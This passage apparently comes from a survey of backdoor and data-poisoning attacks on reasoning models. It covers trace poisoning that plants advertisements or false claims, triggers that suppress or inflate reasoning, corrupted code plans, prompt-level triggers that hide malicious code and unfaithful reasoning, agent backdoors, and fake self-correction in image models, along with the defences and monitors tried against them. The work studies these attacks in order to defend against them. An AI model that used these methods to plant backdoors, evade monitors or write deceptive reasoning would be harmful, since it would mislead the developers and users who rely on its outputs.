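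The training data covered the target topic, though not the target questions. The poisoned traces discuss online privacy and recommend the product. A simpler version pastes the biased trace onto the end of the chemistry solution, so the training text contains a nearly complete treatment of a privacy question. The model may be transferring a way of reasoning between subjects, as Chaudhari and colleagues suggest, or it may just be drawing on the VPN material in its training data. Training on traces that never mention the product or its field would help distinguish these explanations, but it is hard to see how the model could then learn which product to recommend.

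Training on the poisoned dataset raised the model's score from 78.0% to 88.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that such gains encourage people to adopt the dataset. But the baseline is the model before any reasoning training, so the 990 clean examples probably caused the gains. Scores stayed about the same when the researchers varied the share of poisoned examples, so someone who compared a poisoned copy with a clean one would see little difference.

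The planted behaviour also lasted through further training. Three more rounds on clean data lowered its success rate from 81% to 80%. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to prefer correct maths solutions over incorrect ones reduced the rate somewhat more, from 60% to 51%, but the model's MATH-500 score fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

### A topic in place of a trigger

Thought-Transfer is a backdoor only in a loose sense. The behaviour appears whenever anyone asks about the topic, without a separate trigger, and Chaudhari and colleagues call the attack "indirect targeted poisoning". In the two chemistry experiments, the planted behaviour never appeared in answers on other subjects, much as a backdoor stays dormant without its trigger. But this is not a demanding test, because an advertisement for a chemistry textbook would be unlikely to appear in an answer about physics anyway.

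The false claim about aromatic molecules fits the definition of a backdoor least well, because the model repeats it when the subject comes up, as it would any other learned error. The web-scraping attack is closer to a backdoor because one kind of request reliably produces one specific, harmful line of code.

The decomposed attack has the same ambiguity, since its trigger is also the problem itself. Defenders can't stop it by removing odd phrases from questions, because there are none, but they also don't need to guess a secret phrase to expose the behaviour. Someone who asked the trained model a few dozen ordinary questions about online privacy would probably notice the same brand in most of the replies.

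### Why ten examples did more than two hundred

The decomposed attack diverted 14% of answers with 210 poisoned examples, while Thought-Transfer got an advertisement into 69% to 79% of responses with ten. The number of poisoned examples therefore can't explain the difference. Chaudhari and colleagues connect the decomposed attack's low success rate with the rule that training answers stay correct, but that rule can't explain the difference either, because their own attack, Thought-Transfer, also follows it.

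A better explanation is whether the poisoned data taught correct answers to the kind of question used in the test. The decomposed attack trained and tested the model on factorial problems, and each poisoned example taught the correct final answer along with the false link. In Thought-Transfer, the poisoned examples taught the model to answer chemistry questions. None contained a correct, unbiased answer to a question about online privacy, so nothing in the poisoned data worked against the advertisement. The variant of the decomposed attack that used wrong answers for one link fits this explanation, since the model's answers were much easier to change when the training answers no longer contradicted the trace.

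The goals also differ in difficulty. A recommendation for a VPN can sit in a reply where everything else is true, whereas a wrong remainder has to replace the correct one, which the model can calculate. Consistent with this, Thought-Transfer reports that false claims succeeded much less often than advertisements (43% versus 79% with related carriers, and 22% versus 69% with unrelated ones). Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false claims compete with what the model learned in its original training.

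Extra reasoning gave the model some chance to recover. The success rate for a false claim fell by 12 points as the thinking budget increased from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but it rose again at 4,096 tokens or more. The rate for advertisements stayed at about 80% throughout, perhaps because there was no error for the model to find.

These explanations remain untested. The two studies, which had four researchers in common, also used models of different sizes and different training methods. One useful experiment would be to apply Thought-Transfer to problems with a single correct number. Another would be to plant the false link between factorials and Fibonacci numbers in the traces of other problems, so that the model was never trained on a factorial question with its correct answer.

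### Auditing a collection of traces

Both teams tried to find their own poisoned examples before training. Foerster and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check each question, trace and answer for logical inconsistencies. It flagged 98.6% of the poisoned factorial examples and about two-thirds of the poisoned programming examples, but also 43.9% of the clean ones, because good traces often contain mistakes and abandoned ideas. Grouping the inconsistencies by type didn't help much, because the model's descriptions of poisoned examples looked like descriptions of ordinary errors.

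Chaudhari and colleagues first tried filtering by perplexity, but a threshold that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is no better than discarding traces at random. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace for consistency. When the carrier and target subjects were related, a threshold that removed 14% of clean traces caught 41% of the poisoned traces made by pasting a biased trace onto the end of a carrier, but only 18% of those in which a model had blended the two. At those rates, filtering a collection like s1K with ten blended examples among 1,000 would discard about 139 clean traces and leave eight of the poisoned ones. Blended traces were easier to spot when the subjects were unrelated.

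Foerster and colleagues consider a language-model check impractical for large datasets, partly because each call took about 45 seconds. At that speed, checking 114,000 traces one at a time would take 59 days, but running 100 calls in parallel would cut this to about 14 hours. False alarms are the more serious objection, though they may do less harm than they seem to. When Guha and colleagues trained on a random half of their maths traces, the average benchmark score fell only from 41.9% to 41.6%. A developer with plenty of data could therefore discard many clean traces without losing much performance, at least if the filter also caught most of the poison. It caught most of the factorial examples but not most of the blended advertisements.

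Neither team reports searching for names that recur in traces but not in the questions or answers. Such a search would pick out ten chemistry solutions that mention the same VPN, but it would be less useful against a false claim, which has no brand name to look for.

Another approach is to examine the trained model as well as the data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that does this and assigns a risk level to each fine-tuning job. The agent can read individual examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, put the same question to the model before and after training, and run a benchmark of harmful requests. The benchmark would probably miss a textbook recommendation, and a summary could easily leave out one sentence about a VPN. Comparing the model's answers before and after training seems more promising for detecting Thought-Transfer,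 but only if the agent asks about the right topic.

Since both attacks leave the questions and answers clean, a developer could also discard the published traces and have a trusted model write new ones. This would remove this kind of poison without the developer having to find it. But it would also lose most of the savings from using a ready-made collection, because generating the traces is a large part of the cost.

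## Triggers that make a model skip its reasoning or prolong it

Most reasoning backdoors change the content of a model's trace, but a trigger can also change its length. Breaking of Thought (BoT) makes a model answer without thinking, which lowers its accuracy. BadReasoner and BadThink make it think for much longer than the question requires, so its answers take longer and cost more.

### An empty thinking section

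Reasoning models separate the trace from the answer with an opening and a closing marker around the thinking section. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues showed in *To Think or Not to Think*, first released in February 2025, that these markers also control whether a model thinks at all. They edited the chat template to add an empty, closed thinking section after every question. The seven open models they tested then skipped their reasoning on at least 90% of problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80%.

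In a reasoning model's training data, an answer nearly always follows the marker that closes the reasoning, so a model given that marker tends to go straight to the answer. One week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed the template to end with the opening marker, which forces the model to start thinking. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods still work with minor adjustments.

Editing the template this way would affect every question, so the model's owner would soon notice. BoT instead makes the model skip its reasoning only when a trigger is present.

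### Training a model to skip on cue

Zhu and colleagues built a set of 400 training examples and poisoned 40% of them by adding the trigger to the question and leaving the thinking section empty. One variant of the attack uses supervised fine-tuning, and the other uses preference optimisation, in which the model sees two responses to each question and learns to favour one. It learns to favour the response with a full reasoning trace when the question is clean and the one with an empty trace when the trigger is present. Preference optimisation was slightly more reliable in early tests.

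The trigger was either a random string or a short conversational question asking for the model's opinion. The question looks natural in a message, but ordinary users might also accidentally activate the backdoor by asking it.

After supervised fine-tuning, eight models skipped their reasoning on 97.6% to 100% of MATH-500 problems and 90% to 100% of AIME problems when given the conversational trigger. Without the trigger, they wrote a reasoning trace at least 96% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call this last figure clean accuracy, although it measures how often the models reasoned rather than whether their answers were correct.

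They give the losses as relative changes from the original models. The table converts these into ordinary percentages and token counts for six of the eight models.

| Model | MATH-500 tokens: original, triggered | MATH-500 accuracy: original, triggered | AIME accuracy: original, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 3,760, 690 | 84.6%, 65.6% | 31.8%, 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 3,298, 389 | 93.0%, 67.4% | 56.7%, 16.7% |
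| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 3,594, 395 | 95.0%, 62.8% | 66.5%, 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3,498, 391 | 96.6%, 70.4% | 69.3%, 17.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,351, 368 | 95.2%, 66.8% | 73.3%, 13.3% |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 1,317, 28 | 72.0%, 16.8% | 23.3%, 6.7% |

Most of the triggered models still solved about two-thirds of the MATH-500 problems. They wrote about 400 tokens or more per problem, which is enough for a short worked solution in the answer itself. Marco-o1 wrote only 28 tokens and lost far more accuracy. BoT removes the thinking section, but models can still work through a problem in their answers, and the loss of accuracy seems to depend partly on how much they do so. On AIME, where the DeepSeek models and QwQ normally use more than 10,000 tokens, a short solution was rarely enough.

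Zhu and colleagues also tried a defence that trains the model to recover after skipping its reasoning. They mixed ordinary examples with ones in which the response begins with an empty thinking section and part of an answer, then starts again with a full reasoning trace. On the smallest DeepSeek model, this lowered the edited template's success rate from 100% to 71.2%, but the backdoor's only to 98.2%.

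### A trigger that works like a dial

*BadReasoner* (2025), by Yi, Fei and colleagues, describes a trigger keyword that controls the length of the reasoning trace. Repeating the keyword makes the trace longer. The attacker publishes the model, then sends questions containing the keyword to any service that a developer builds on it.

To create the training traces, Yi and colleagues gave another language model a correct solution and asked it to add a fixed number of redundant steps, such as checking the result or trying a second method. The number of extra steps matched the number of times the keyword appeared. They fine-tuned each model on 200 of these examples and 100 clean ones. Models trained on up to three repetitions of the keyword wrote still longer traces when it appeared four times.

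One keyword made the output about 2 to 4 times as long as that of models fine-tuned only on clean data, and two made it about 3 to 6 times as long. Accuracy usually stayed level or rose. Yi and colleagues suggest that even redundant steps can help a model reason, but a comparison with the original model suggests another explanation. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on MATH-500. The first row is from Zhu and colleagues, and the others are from Yi and colleagues, who used a sample of 100 problems.

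| Version of the model | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,298 | 93.0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data, no keyword | 272 | 38% |
| Backdoored, no keyword | 254 | 45% |
| Backdoored, one keyword | 704 | 61% |
| Backdoored, two keywords | 859 | 64% |

The fine-tuning data consisted mostly of traces under 500 tokens, which apparently taught the model to reason briefly and badly. The trigger then restored some of the lost reasoning, but even the longest "overthinking" traces were about a quarter of the original length. A developer who compared this model with the original on a few dozen competition problems would notice the loss of accuracy, even without knowing about the keyword. The experiment shows that a trigger can control length by degrees, but not that the attack can make a fully capable reasoning model waste several times its normal effort.

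Asking the model to be concise did not stop the attack. With that instruction, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 139 tokens on GSM8K without a keyword and 386 with two keywords. Retraining on 100 clean examples did not remove the backdoor either.

### Filler before the solution

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an attack released in November 2025, lengthens the trace far more. The trigger is an ordinary request to check the work, phrased in unusually formal language. Each poisoned trace adds a long passage of filler before the original reasoning and keeps the correct answer.

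The filler has to sound like mathematical reasoning without contributing any steps. In each round, GPT-4o wrote eight candidate passages, using real traces as examples, and scored them for similarity to those traces (weighted 60%) and fluency (40%). The three best candidates guided the next round, and the attackers kept the highest-scoring passage after three rounds. Because GPT-4o struggled to write such long passages at once, the attackers had it write in chunks, each continuing from the end of the last.

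With the longer of two main filler lengths, triggered traces were 11 to 18 times the normal length on MATH-500 and 51 to 64 times on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues think the increase is larger on GSM8K because its questions invite more open-ended reasoning. A simpler explanation is that normal GSM8K traces are shorter, so the same amount of filler increases their length by a larger factor.

The claim that answers are unaffected holds better for large models than for small ones. With the longer filler, accuracy did not change on either benchmark for the 14-billion-parameter model, and it changed slightly for the 32-billion one, only on MATH-500. But the published change on GSM8K was −81.73% for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and −85.71% for Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model. Under the paper's formula, negative numbers mean improvement, which is implausible for changes this large.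 If they are relative losses, −85.71% would fit a fall from 14 correct answers to 2.

Each test used only 15 questions, so even a result of no change is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues also removed outliers and "degenerate traces" after the runs, which could have hidden some failures. The abstract's figure of over 17 times is closest to the results for the 14-billion-parameter model (17.12 times) and the 1.5-billion-parameter model (17.58 times). The smaller of these two models lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

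To test whether the filler looked natural, they trained a classifier on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. It separated triggered traces from clean ones with 66.67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 88.89% on a cruder version of the attack that repeated the original reasoning. Both figures are multiples of one-ninth, so the test set may have been very small. The features left out the total length of the trace, which is the most obvious difference between triggered and clean traces.

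### The cost of one triggered answer

Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model running on four A100 graphics cards took 5 to 10 seconds to generate a normal response of about 300 tokens. With the trigger, it generated about 10,000 tokens and took 3 to 5 minutes.

The following is arithmetic based on that result, at an assumed price of $2 per million output tokens:

- A normal response costs 300 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0006.
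- A triggered response costs 10,000 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.02.
- The trigger therefore adds 9,700 tokens, about $0.019, and roughly 3 to 5 minutes of waiting.

A service that handled 100,000 such requests a day would normally pay $60 a day. If 1% of them contained the trigger, the daily bill would rise by about $19, or almost a third. The delay could matter more, because other users might have to queue. Those 1,000 requests would take 50 to 83 hours if the same hardware processed them one at a time.

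An attacker who pays per token would also pay for the wasted tokens, so the attack makes more sense against a service that is free or charges a flat fee. Liu and colleagues also describe a plug-in that adds the trigger to other people's requests, in which case those people or their employer would pay.

### What length can reveal

Scoring answers against an answer key cannot detect the tokens wasted when a trigger prolongs reasoning, because a correct answer scores the same after 300 tokens as after 10,000. BadReasoner's triggered answers could even make the model look better. Defenders also have to measure output length, time or cost.

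A fixed token limit caps the damage but is a poor detector. DeepSeek-R1-7B normally uses about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so a limit that allows for hard mathematics would also allow a 10,000-token answer to a grade-school question. A tighter limit could make BadThink more harmful, because its filler comes before the reasoning. If the limit cut off the trace during the filler, the model would have to answer before solving the problem. BadReasoner adds its redundant steps after a correct solution, so cutting those traces short should do less harm.

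The same problem affects a tool that Zhu and colleagues built to stop ordinary overthinking. A small model checks the trace every 200 tokens and closes the thinking section when the reasoning seems sufficient or redundant. On four DeepSeek models, the tool cut tokens on MATH-500 by 69% to 74% without lowering accuracy. The tool might flag BadReasoner's repeated checks as redundant, but stopping BadThink's filler early would leave the model without a solution.

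A daily budget for each customer counts usage across many requests, so it would limit an attacker who sends the trigger from one account, even at BadReasoner's lower multiples of normal reasoning length. It would be less useful against a plug-in that spread the trigger across thousands of accounts. Liu and colleagues recommend watching for jumps in reasoning length while answers remain correct, then looking for phrases those requests share.

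Comparing token counts across similar questions is probably the best way to detect a large increase in reasoning length. A grade-school problem that takes 33 times as many tokens as similar problems is easy to spot, but one that takes twice as many could simply be harder. The defender could also reword a suspicious question and run it again. BadThink's trigger depends on unusual phrasing, so a plain paraphrase might remove it, and a much shorter trace with the same answer would be good evidence of a backdoor. Rerunning every request would be expensive, but the defender needs to rerun only those with the longest traces.

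The attackers put the same optimised filler passage in front of every poisoned trace, so a triggered model may repeat much of it from one question to the next. A search for long stretches of shared text could also detect the attack, even if each trace looked natural on its own. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues tested any of these length checks against their attacks.

Skipped reasoning is easier to notice than prolonged reasoning, because a program can check whether the thinking section is empty. But some systems are designed to skip thinking on easy questions to save money, so an empty section is suspicious mainly when the question is hard.

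### Slowdowns and skips that need no backdoor

Text can also prolong the reasoning of a model that nobody has tampered with. OVERTHINK hides unrelated puzzles such as Sudoku in documents that a model might retrieve, and the model spends tokens on them. In a test on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the puzzle text more than doubled the length of the trace in 20% of runs, compared with 94% for BadThink. Liu and colleagues, who developed BadThink, ran this test, which may have favored their method, but a planted response could well be more reliable than a distraction.

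Text can also shorten reasoning. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) discusses prompts containing long chains of thought that make DeepSeek-R1 stop reasoning early. Zhu and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find short strings that make a model skip its thinking section. Strings optimised on ten MATH-500 problems worked on 92% to 98% of the other 490, depending on the model. Strings found on some DeepSeek models also worked on others in the same family, with success rates of 75% to 94% on MATH-500.

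A string like that closely resembles a trigger, since the same text produces the same behaviour on almost any question. But Wu (2025) explains in *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models* that a backdoor attacker creates a shortcut during training, while an attacker using such a string searches for a prompt that gets past the reasoning of an existing model.

A defender who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor can run the same input on the developer's original model. If the original also skips or prolongs its reasoning, the input is enough to explain the problem, and replacing the downloaded copy will not help. If only the downloaded copy does so, the cause is more likely in its weights or template, and filtering out one suspicious phrase would leave the backdoor in place.

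## Corrupted reasoning in code models, agents and image models

Most of the experiments described so far used questions with one correct answer, so testers could count the wrong answers. Programs are harder to judge because many different programs can solve the same problem, and one that solves it may also do something harmful. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can also reach the right result through bad steps. A question about an image may have a correct answer, but nobody can confirm it from the reasoning trace alone. Mistakes by code models and agents can also do more direct damage, because a computer may run the program or carry out the action before anyone reads the reasoning.

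### A plan that another model turns into code

Small code models often do better when they have a plan to follow, so some developers use a separate model to write the steps in ordinary English and pass them to the code model. *SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacks the planning model because tampering with a large code model would take far more resources. The attacker poisons the planner's training data, fine-tunes the planner on it and uploads the result to a public model hub.

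Each poisoned example reverses a comparison in the plan. If the user wants the largest number in a list, a sound plan updates the result whenever it finds a greater number. The corrupted plan updates the result whenever it finds a smaller one, so code that follows it returns the minimum. The trigger is a pair of asterisks, which people often add for emphasis, around one word of the request. Jin and colleagues chose the word by measuring which part of the request a small code model linked most closely to the comparison. In one example, asterisks around other words in the same request had no effect.

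The SABER attack poisoned 540 of 9,000 training examples, or 6% of the total and 72% of the 754 that contained a suitable comparison. The planner then wrote the planted plan in 80.95% of triggered tests on HumanEval and 72.73% on OpenEval, two sets of Python problems. Those sets contain 164 and 178 problems, but the percentages fit 17 successes out of 21 and 16 out of 22. If so, SABER's lead of about five points over an older attack comes from a single problem on each set. With 4% of the data poisoned, both older attacks tested did better than SABER.

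However, SABER's trigger is much harder to notice. Three graduate students flagged about 3% of its samples, compared with 86% and 100% for the older attacks, which insert a meaningless pair of letters. The published samples show only the requests. Readers would be much more likely to notice the attack if they also saw a plan that tried to find the largest number by keeping smaller ones.

The corrupted plans damaged the final programs less than expected from the success rates. With the poisoned planner, eight DeepSeek and Qwen code models solved two to six fewer HumanEval problems than with the clean one. If the planner reversed about 17 comparisons, the code models probably ignored or corrected many of them. The code model also receives the original request, so it can detect when the plan does not match it. Jin and colleagues present the small loss as a sign of stealth, but it also means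 that many of the planted steps had no effect.

### Repairing the training examples

The same group proposed a defence the following year, *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-R1 checks whether the plan in each training example solves the problem and looks for odd formatting that might be a trigger. If an example seems suspicious, GPT-3.5 writes a new plan for it, guided by three similar examples that passed the check. The planner then trains on the repaired data.

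With 6% of the data poisoned, GUARD lowered SABER's success rate from 80.95% to 19.05% on HumanEval and from 72.73% to 36.36% on OpenEval. These rates are consistent with drops from 17 successes to 4 and from 16 to 8. An older method that removes suspicious examples left 9 successes on OpenEval, so GUARD's advantage there was again one problem. Jin and colleagues tested GUARD only against SABER and do not report how many clean examples it flagged. The repair step could also copy an error if the check missed a poisoned example among the three that guide the repair.

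A more basic limitation is that GUARD needs the training data. SABER's attacker trains the planner privately and shares only the finished model, so someone who downloads it has no data to clean. GUARD would be more useful to a developer who trains a planner on a public dataset.

Running the finished program on test cases can also catch this attack, since a function that returns the smallest number instead of the largest will fail almost any test. Such tests won't catch harmful code that leaves the program's normal output unchanged.

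### Programs that still pass their tests

In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) attacked six recent reasoning models through their prompts. They assume the attacker runs a prompt-improvement service or intercepts the prompt on its way to the model. The attacker first has the victim's model invent a trigger suited to the task, such as an unusual comment or a few lines of code that never run. The final prompt contains the user's question with this trigger added, two worked examples (one with the trigger and one without), and a plain-language rule for what to do when the trigger appears.

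They tested three versions. The basic version gives the model only the rule. The "unfaithful" version also tells the model not to mention the trigger, and the "unfaithful reasoning" version adds an instruction to argue convincingly for the planted answer.

When the task was to write a program, the planted code wasted time in a loop, filled up memory, sent the user's network address to a server, or installed a package that gave the attacker remote access. Chua and colleagues designed all four attacks to leave the program's answer correct. In one problem, the solution only had to print the first letter of a word followed by three fixed letters, but the triggered programs first installed and ran an outside package.

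The table gives their results for the unfaithful version on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Accuracy is the share of problems solved correctly. Both columns without the trigger still use the attacker's prompt.

| Model | Attack success, with trigger | Attack success, without trigger | Accuracy, with trigger | Accuracy, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 7.3% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
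| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 5.2% | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 80.3% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 20.6% | 88.0% | 86.0% |

On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded more than a third of the time even without the trigger, which makes it more like a malicious instruction whose condition the model sometimes ignores than a dormant backdoor. The attack also reduced accuracy by 10 points on Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 points on GPT-5.5, contrary to the claim that it has little or no effect.

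As with BadChain, an attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has little need for a trigger, because they could ask for the harmful code every time.

Chua and colleagues used the unfaithful-reasoning version of the attack on multiple-choice questions about code. It succeeded 86% to 99% of the time on five models but only 4.1% of the time on GPT-5.5. With the other two versions, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer 44.0% of the time when told to hide the trigger and 59.5% when given only the rule. The instruction to argue for a wrong answer apparently made the model less likely to comply, though the researchers did not test why. When the models had to predict a program's output, the attack succeeded 42.6% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 69% to 84% on the others.

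### How three defences fared against AKRASIA

Chua and colleagues then applied three defences. ONION deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely. Chain-of-Scrutiny checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, and PeerGuard has several models check each other's reasoning for faults. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded. The success rates without a defence match those for the multiple-choice questions.

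| Model | No defence | ONION | Chain-of-Scrutiny | PeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 55.4% | 9.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 13.9% | 2.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.3% | 61.6% | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.2% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 87.1% | 75.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.2% | 72.4% | 65.8% | 98.3% |

Chain-of-Scrutiny clearly worked only on Claude Sonnet 5, and no other defence clearly worked on any model. Chua and colleagues also say all three defences worked well on GPT-5.5, but the attack nearly always failed on that model even without a defence. On the other models, the attack still succeeded more than 55% of the time in 14 of 15 tests.

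Some of the rates are higher with a defence than without one. On Qwen, for example, the rate rose from 87.1% to 98.8% with PeerGuard. It seems more likely that the two columns count different things, such as all triggered questions in one and only some in the other, than that the defences made the attack stronger. The exact reductions are therefore less reliable than the general finding that most attacks got through.

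That finding is plausible for Chain-of-Scrutiny, because this version of the attack includes an instruction to write reasoning that supports the wrong answer. ONION has a different problem, because ordinary code is full of symbols and names that a model of English assigns low probability.

AKRASIA does not test shuffling, the defence tested in BadChain, because shuffling damages the meaning of the prompt and greatly lowers accuracy. There is therefore no evidence that the attack would survive it. Shuffling the worked examples would not remove the rule, which appears separately in the instructions.

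Human reviewers did somewhat better than the automated defences, at least on the basic version. Two developers each reviewed 35 samples in seven groups, giving ten judgements per group. They spotted the trigger in eight of ten basic samples, but in only three or four of ten when the prompt told the model to hide it. They found every wrong answer from the basic version and 30% to 70% of those from the concealed versions. These rates are imprecise because there were so few judgements, and developers who were looking for an attack may have been more careful than ordinary users.

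The tests involved no real victims, since the package was on a test version of Python's public package index and the models solved benchmark problems. However, the researchers sent the prompts to actual commercial models, not simulated ones. The rule is in plain language, so a user could defend against the attack by comparing the prompt they wrote with the one that reached the model. Running unfamiliar code without network access would stop two of the four payloads, and limits on time and memory would contain the others.

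### When a corrupted step becomes an action

A coding assistant that runs its own programs is an agent. Agents usually alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result, which is added to the text they use for the next thought. A corrupted thought can therefore make an agent send a message or delete a file several steps before it gives a final answer. Some actions, such as making a payment or leaking a file, may be impossible to undo, whereas a wrong sum in a trace can be corrected afterwards.

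Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, sort backdoors in agents by their final outcome and by where the trigger appears. Suppose a company's agent books train tickets. The trigger could be a phrase in an employee's request or a word on a web page that the agent reads while searching for fares. The agent might then buy the wrong ticket, or it might write a thought that a seller chosen by the attacker is more reliable and buy the right ticket from that seller. In the second case, the employee gets a valid ticket and has no reason to read the log.

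An attacker can plant such a behaviour by fine-tuning the agent on whole sequences of thoughts and actions, some of which contain the trigger and a corrupted step. This works like the poisoned traces for mathematics, but the corruption is harder to score. There are many reasonable ways to search for a ticket, so a tester can't treat every departure from a reference sequence as an attack. Yang and colleagues report that every type of attack they tried was highly effective on AgentInstruct and ToolBench, two datasets of agent tasks. Tests on datasets don't show what a deployed agent would do, especially if its tools asked for confirmation before spending money.

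An agent also has parts that an ordinary chatbot may lack, and an attacker can plant a trigger in any of them. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) separates attacks on the agent's planning, memory and tools. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 43.58% of planning attacks, 60.28% of tool attacks and 77.97% of memory attacks. The memory figure is plausibly high because agents store notes and read them again later, so a planted note could affect a task that the attacker never saw. These figures don't measure harm, since a trigger can stay in the agent's text without causing a bad action.

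Defenders can compare each action with the thought before it and with the user's original request. The first comparison would catch an agent that planned to look up fares and then uploaded a file. It would miss an agent that first wrote a plausible reason for the upload, so the second comparison matters more. They can also limit what the agent may do without approval, which would reduce the damage from a corrupted step even if every check of the reasoning missed it.

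### A second look that changes the answer

In image models, the trigger can be a mark on the picture, such as a small logo, or a faint pattern spread across it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, describe how an attacker turns an ordinary training example into a poisoned one. The original consists of an image I, a question Q, correct reasoning r and a correct answer y. The attacker adds a visual trigger Θ to the image, puts an extra turn h after the reasoning, and replaces the answer with a planted one, ỹ:

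(I, Q, r, y) → (I ⊕ Θ, Q, [r; h], ỹ)

BadChain's poisoned demonstrations also put a false step after correct working, but here the false step, h, looks like self-correction. Reasoning models often reconsider their work and fix real mistakes, so a reader has little reason to distrust h. After training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the model adds h when the trigger appears.

In *ReShift*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind. They had another model write the misleading turns, then trained the target model with both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The target model earned a reward for reaching the planted answer, using a phrase that signals reflection, and becoming less certain of its next words at some point in the trace.

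In one example, the model has to say whether a pool of water is frozen, fresh, dirty or boiling. The clean model chooses "fresh". With the trigger in the image, the backdoored model first writes that the water looks relatively clear and that "fresh" seems plausible. It then pauses to think again, describes the water as murky, and answers "dirty". The attack doesn't follow the formula exactly, because the model had already called the water "somewhat murky" before the pause. A reader could notice that the model describes the water as both clear and murky, but would need the image to tell which is right.

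Dou and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the planted answer on 97% of triggered questions from A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs, and on all of those from ScienceQA. It did so on 74% and 79% of triggered questions from two harder benchmarks absent from its training data. Without the trigger, the model switched to the planted answer at most 4% of the time on the first two benchmarks, and its accuracy was about normal.

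Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the attack on the same model. With ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded on about 95% of questions from both A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, but with reinforcement learning it succeeded on only 75.0% and 58.5%. They counted a success only if the trace contained the misleading turn as well as the planted answer, which may explain part of the gap from the original results. This does not explain why reinforcement learning, which was supposed to strengthen the attack, weakened it.

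The two teams also disagree about how the model's uncertainty changes at the turn. Dou and colleagues found that the model became less certain of its next words, and they rewarded it for this. Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty rose when a clean model reconsidered honestly but fell when a backdoored model made its planted turn, and they base a detector on this difference. Zhang and colleagues' result would be expected if the model had nearly memorized the turn, but the rebuilt models may simply differ from the originals.

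### Checking the trace against the picture

In the original tests of ReShift, two existing detectors scored between 9% and 17%, which Dou and colleagues describe as close to random guessing. But random guessing between "triggered" and "clean" would be right about half the time if there were equal numbers of each. The scores make more sense as the share of triggered samples that the detectors caught, and they are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate.

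A monitor catches far more attacks when it is given the image as well as the text. Zhang and colleagues gave one model the question and the trace, and gave another the image as well. They set both to raise false alarms on about 5% of clean traces. On A-OKVQA and ScienceQA, the text-only monitor caught 50% to 56% of ReShift's successful attacks, and the one with the image caught 93% to 99%. This fits the pool example, where the text gives a reason for the planted answer and only the picture shows that the reason is false.

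Seeing the image helped the monitor less on the harder benchmarks, MathVista and MMMU, where it caught between 16% and 79% of cases with the image. These benchmarks include mathematics and specialist subjects, so the monitor may often have been unable to work out the right answer itself. A validity check is limited by what the checker knows, so an image is little help to a checker that can't interpret it.

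Both teams worked only with benchmark questions and added the triggers to image files. They did not test a camera, a robot or a vehicle. In one multiple-choice example from Zhang and colleagues, a model recognises a stop sign but then reasons its way from the correct answer to a wrong one. A driving system that made the same error might fail to stop.

A physical trigger would also have to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Dou and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used a physical trigger against driving models, so an attacker may not need access to the image file. Neither study combined a physical trigger with a planted change in the reasoning.

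## Whether stronger reasoners are more susceptible

Xiang and colleagues concluded from their BadChain experiments that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to the attack. Averaged over six benchmarks, two triggers and two ways of prompting, the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama2. If this pattern holds generally, reasoning backdoors will become more dangerous as models improve.

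### A ranking of four models

The table compares these rates with each model's accuracy without an attack. The accuracy figures and the last three columns are averages of the published results. "Letter" is the letter-joining task.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | ASR, all tests | ASR, without Letter | ASR, symbol trigger, ordinary prompting | ASR, phrase trigger, ordinary prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
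| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| PaLM2 | 66% | 87.1% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama2 | 58% | 76.6% | 83.7% | 71.8% | 80.9% |

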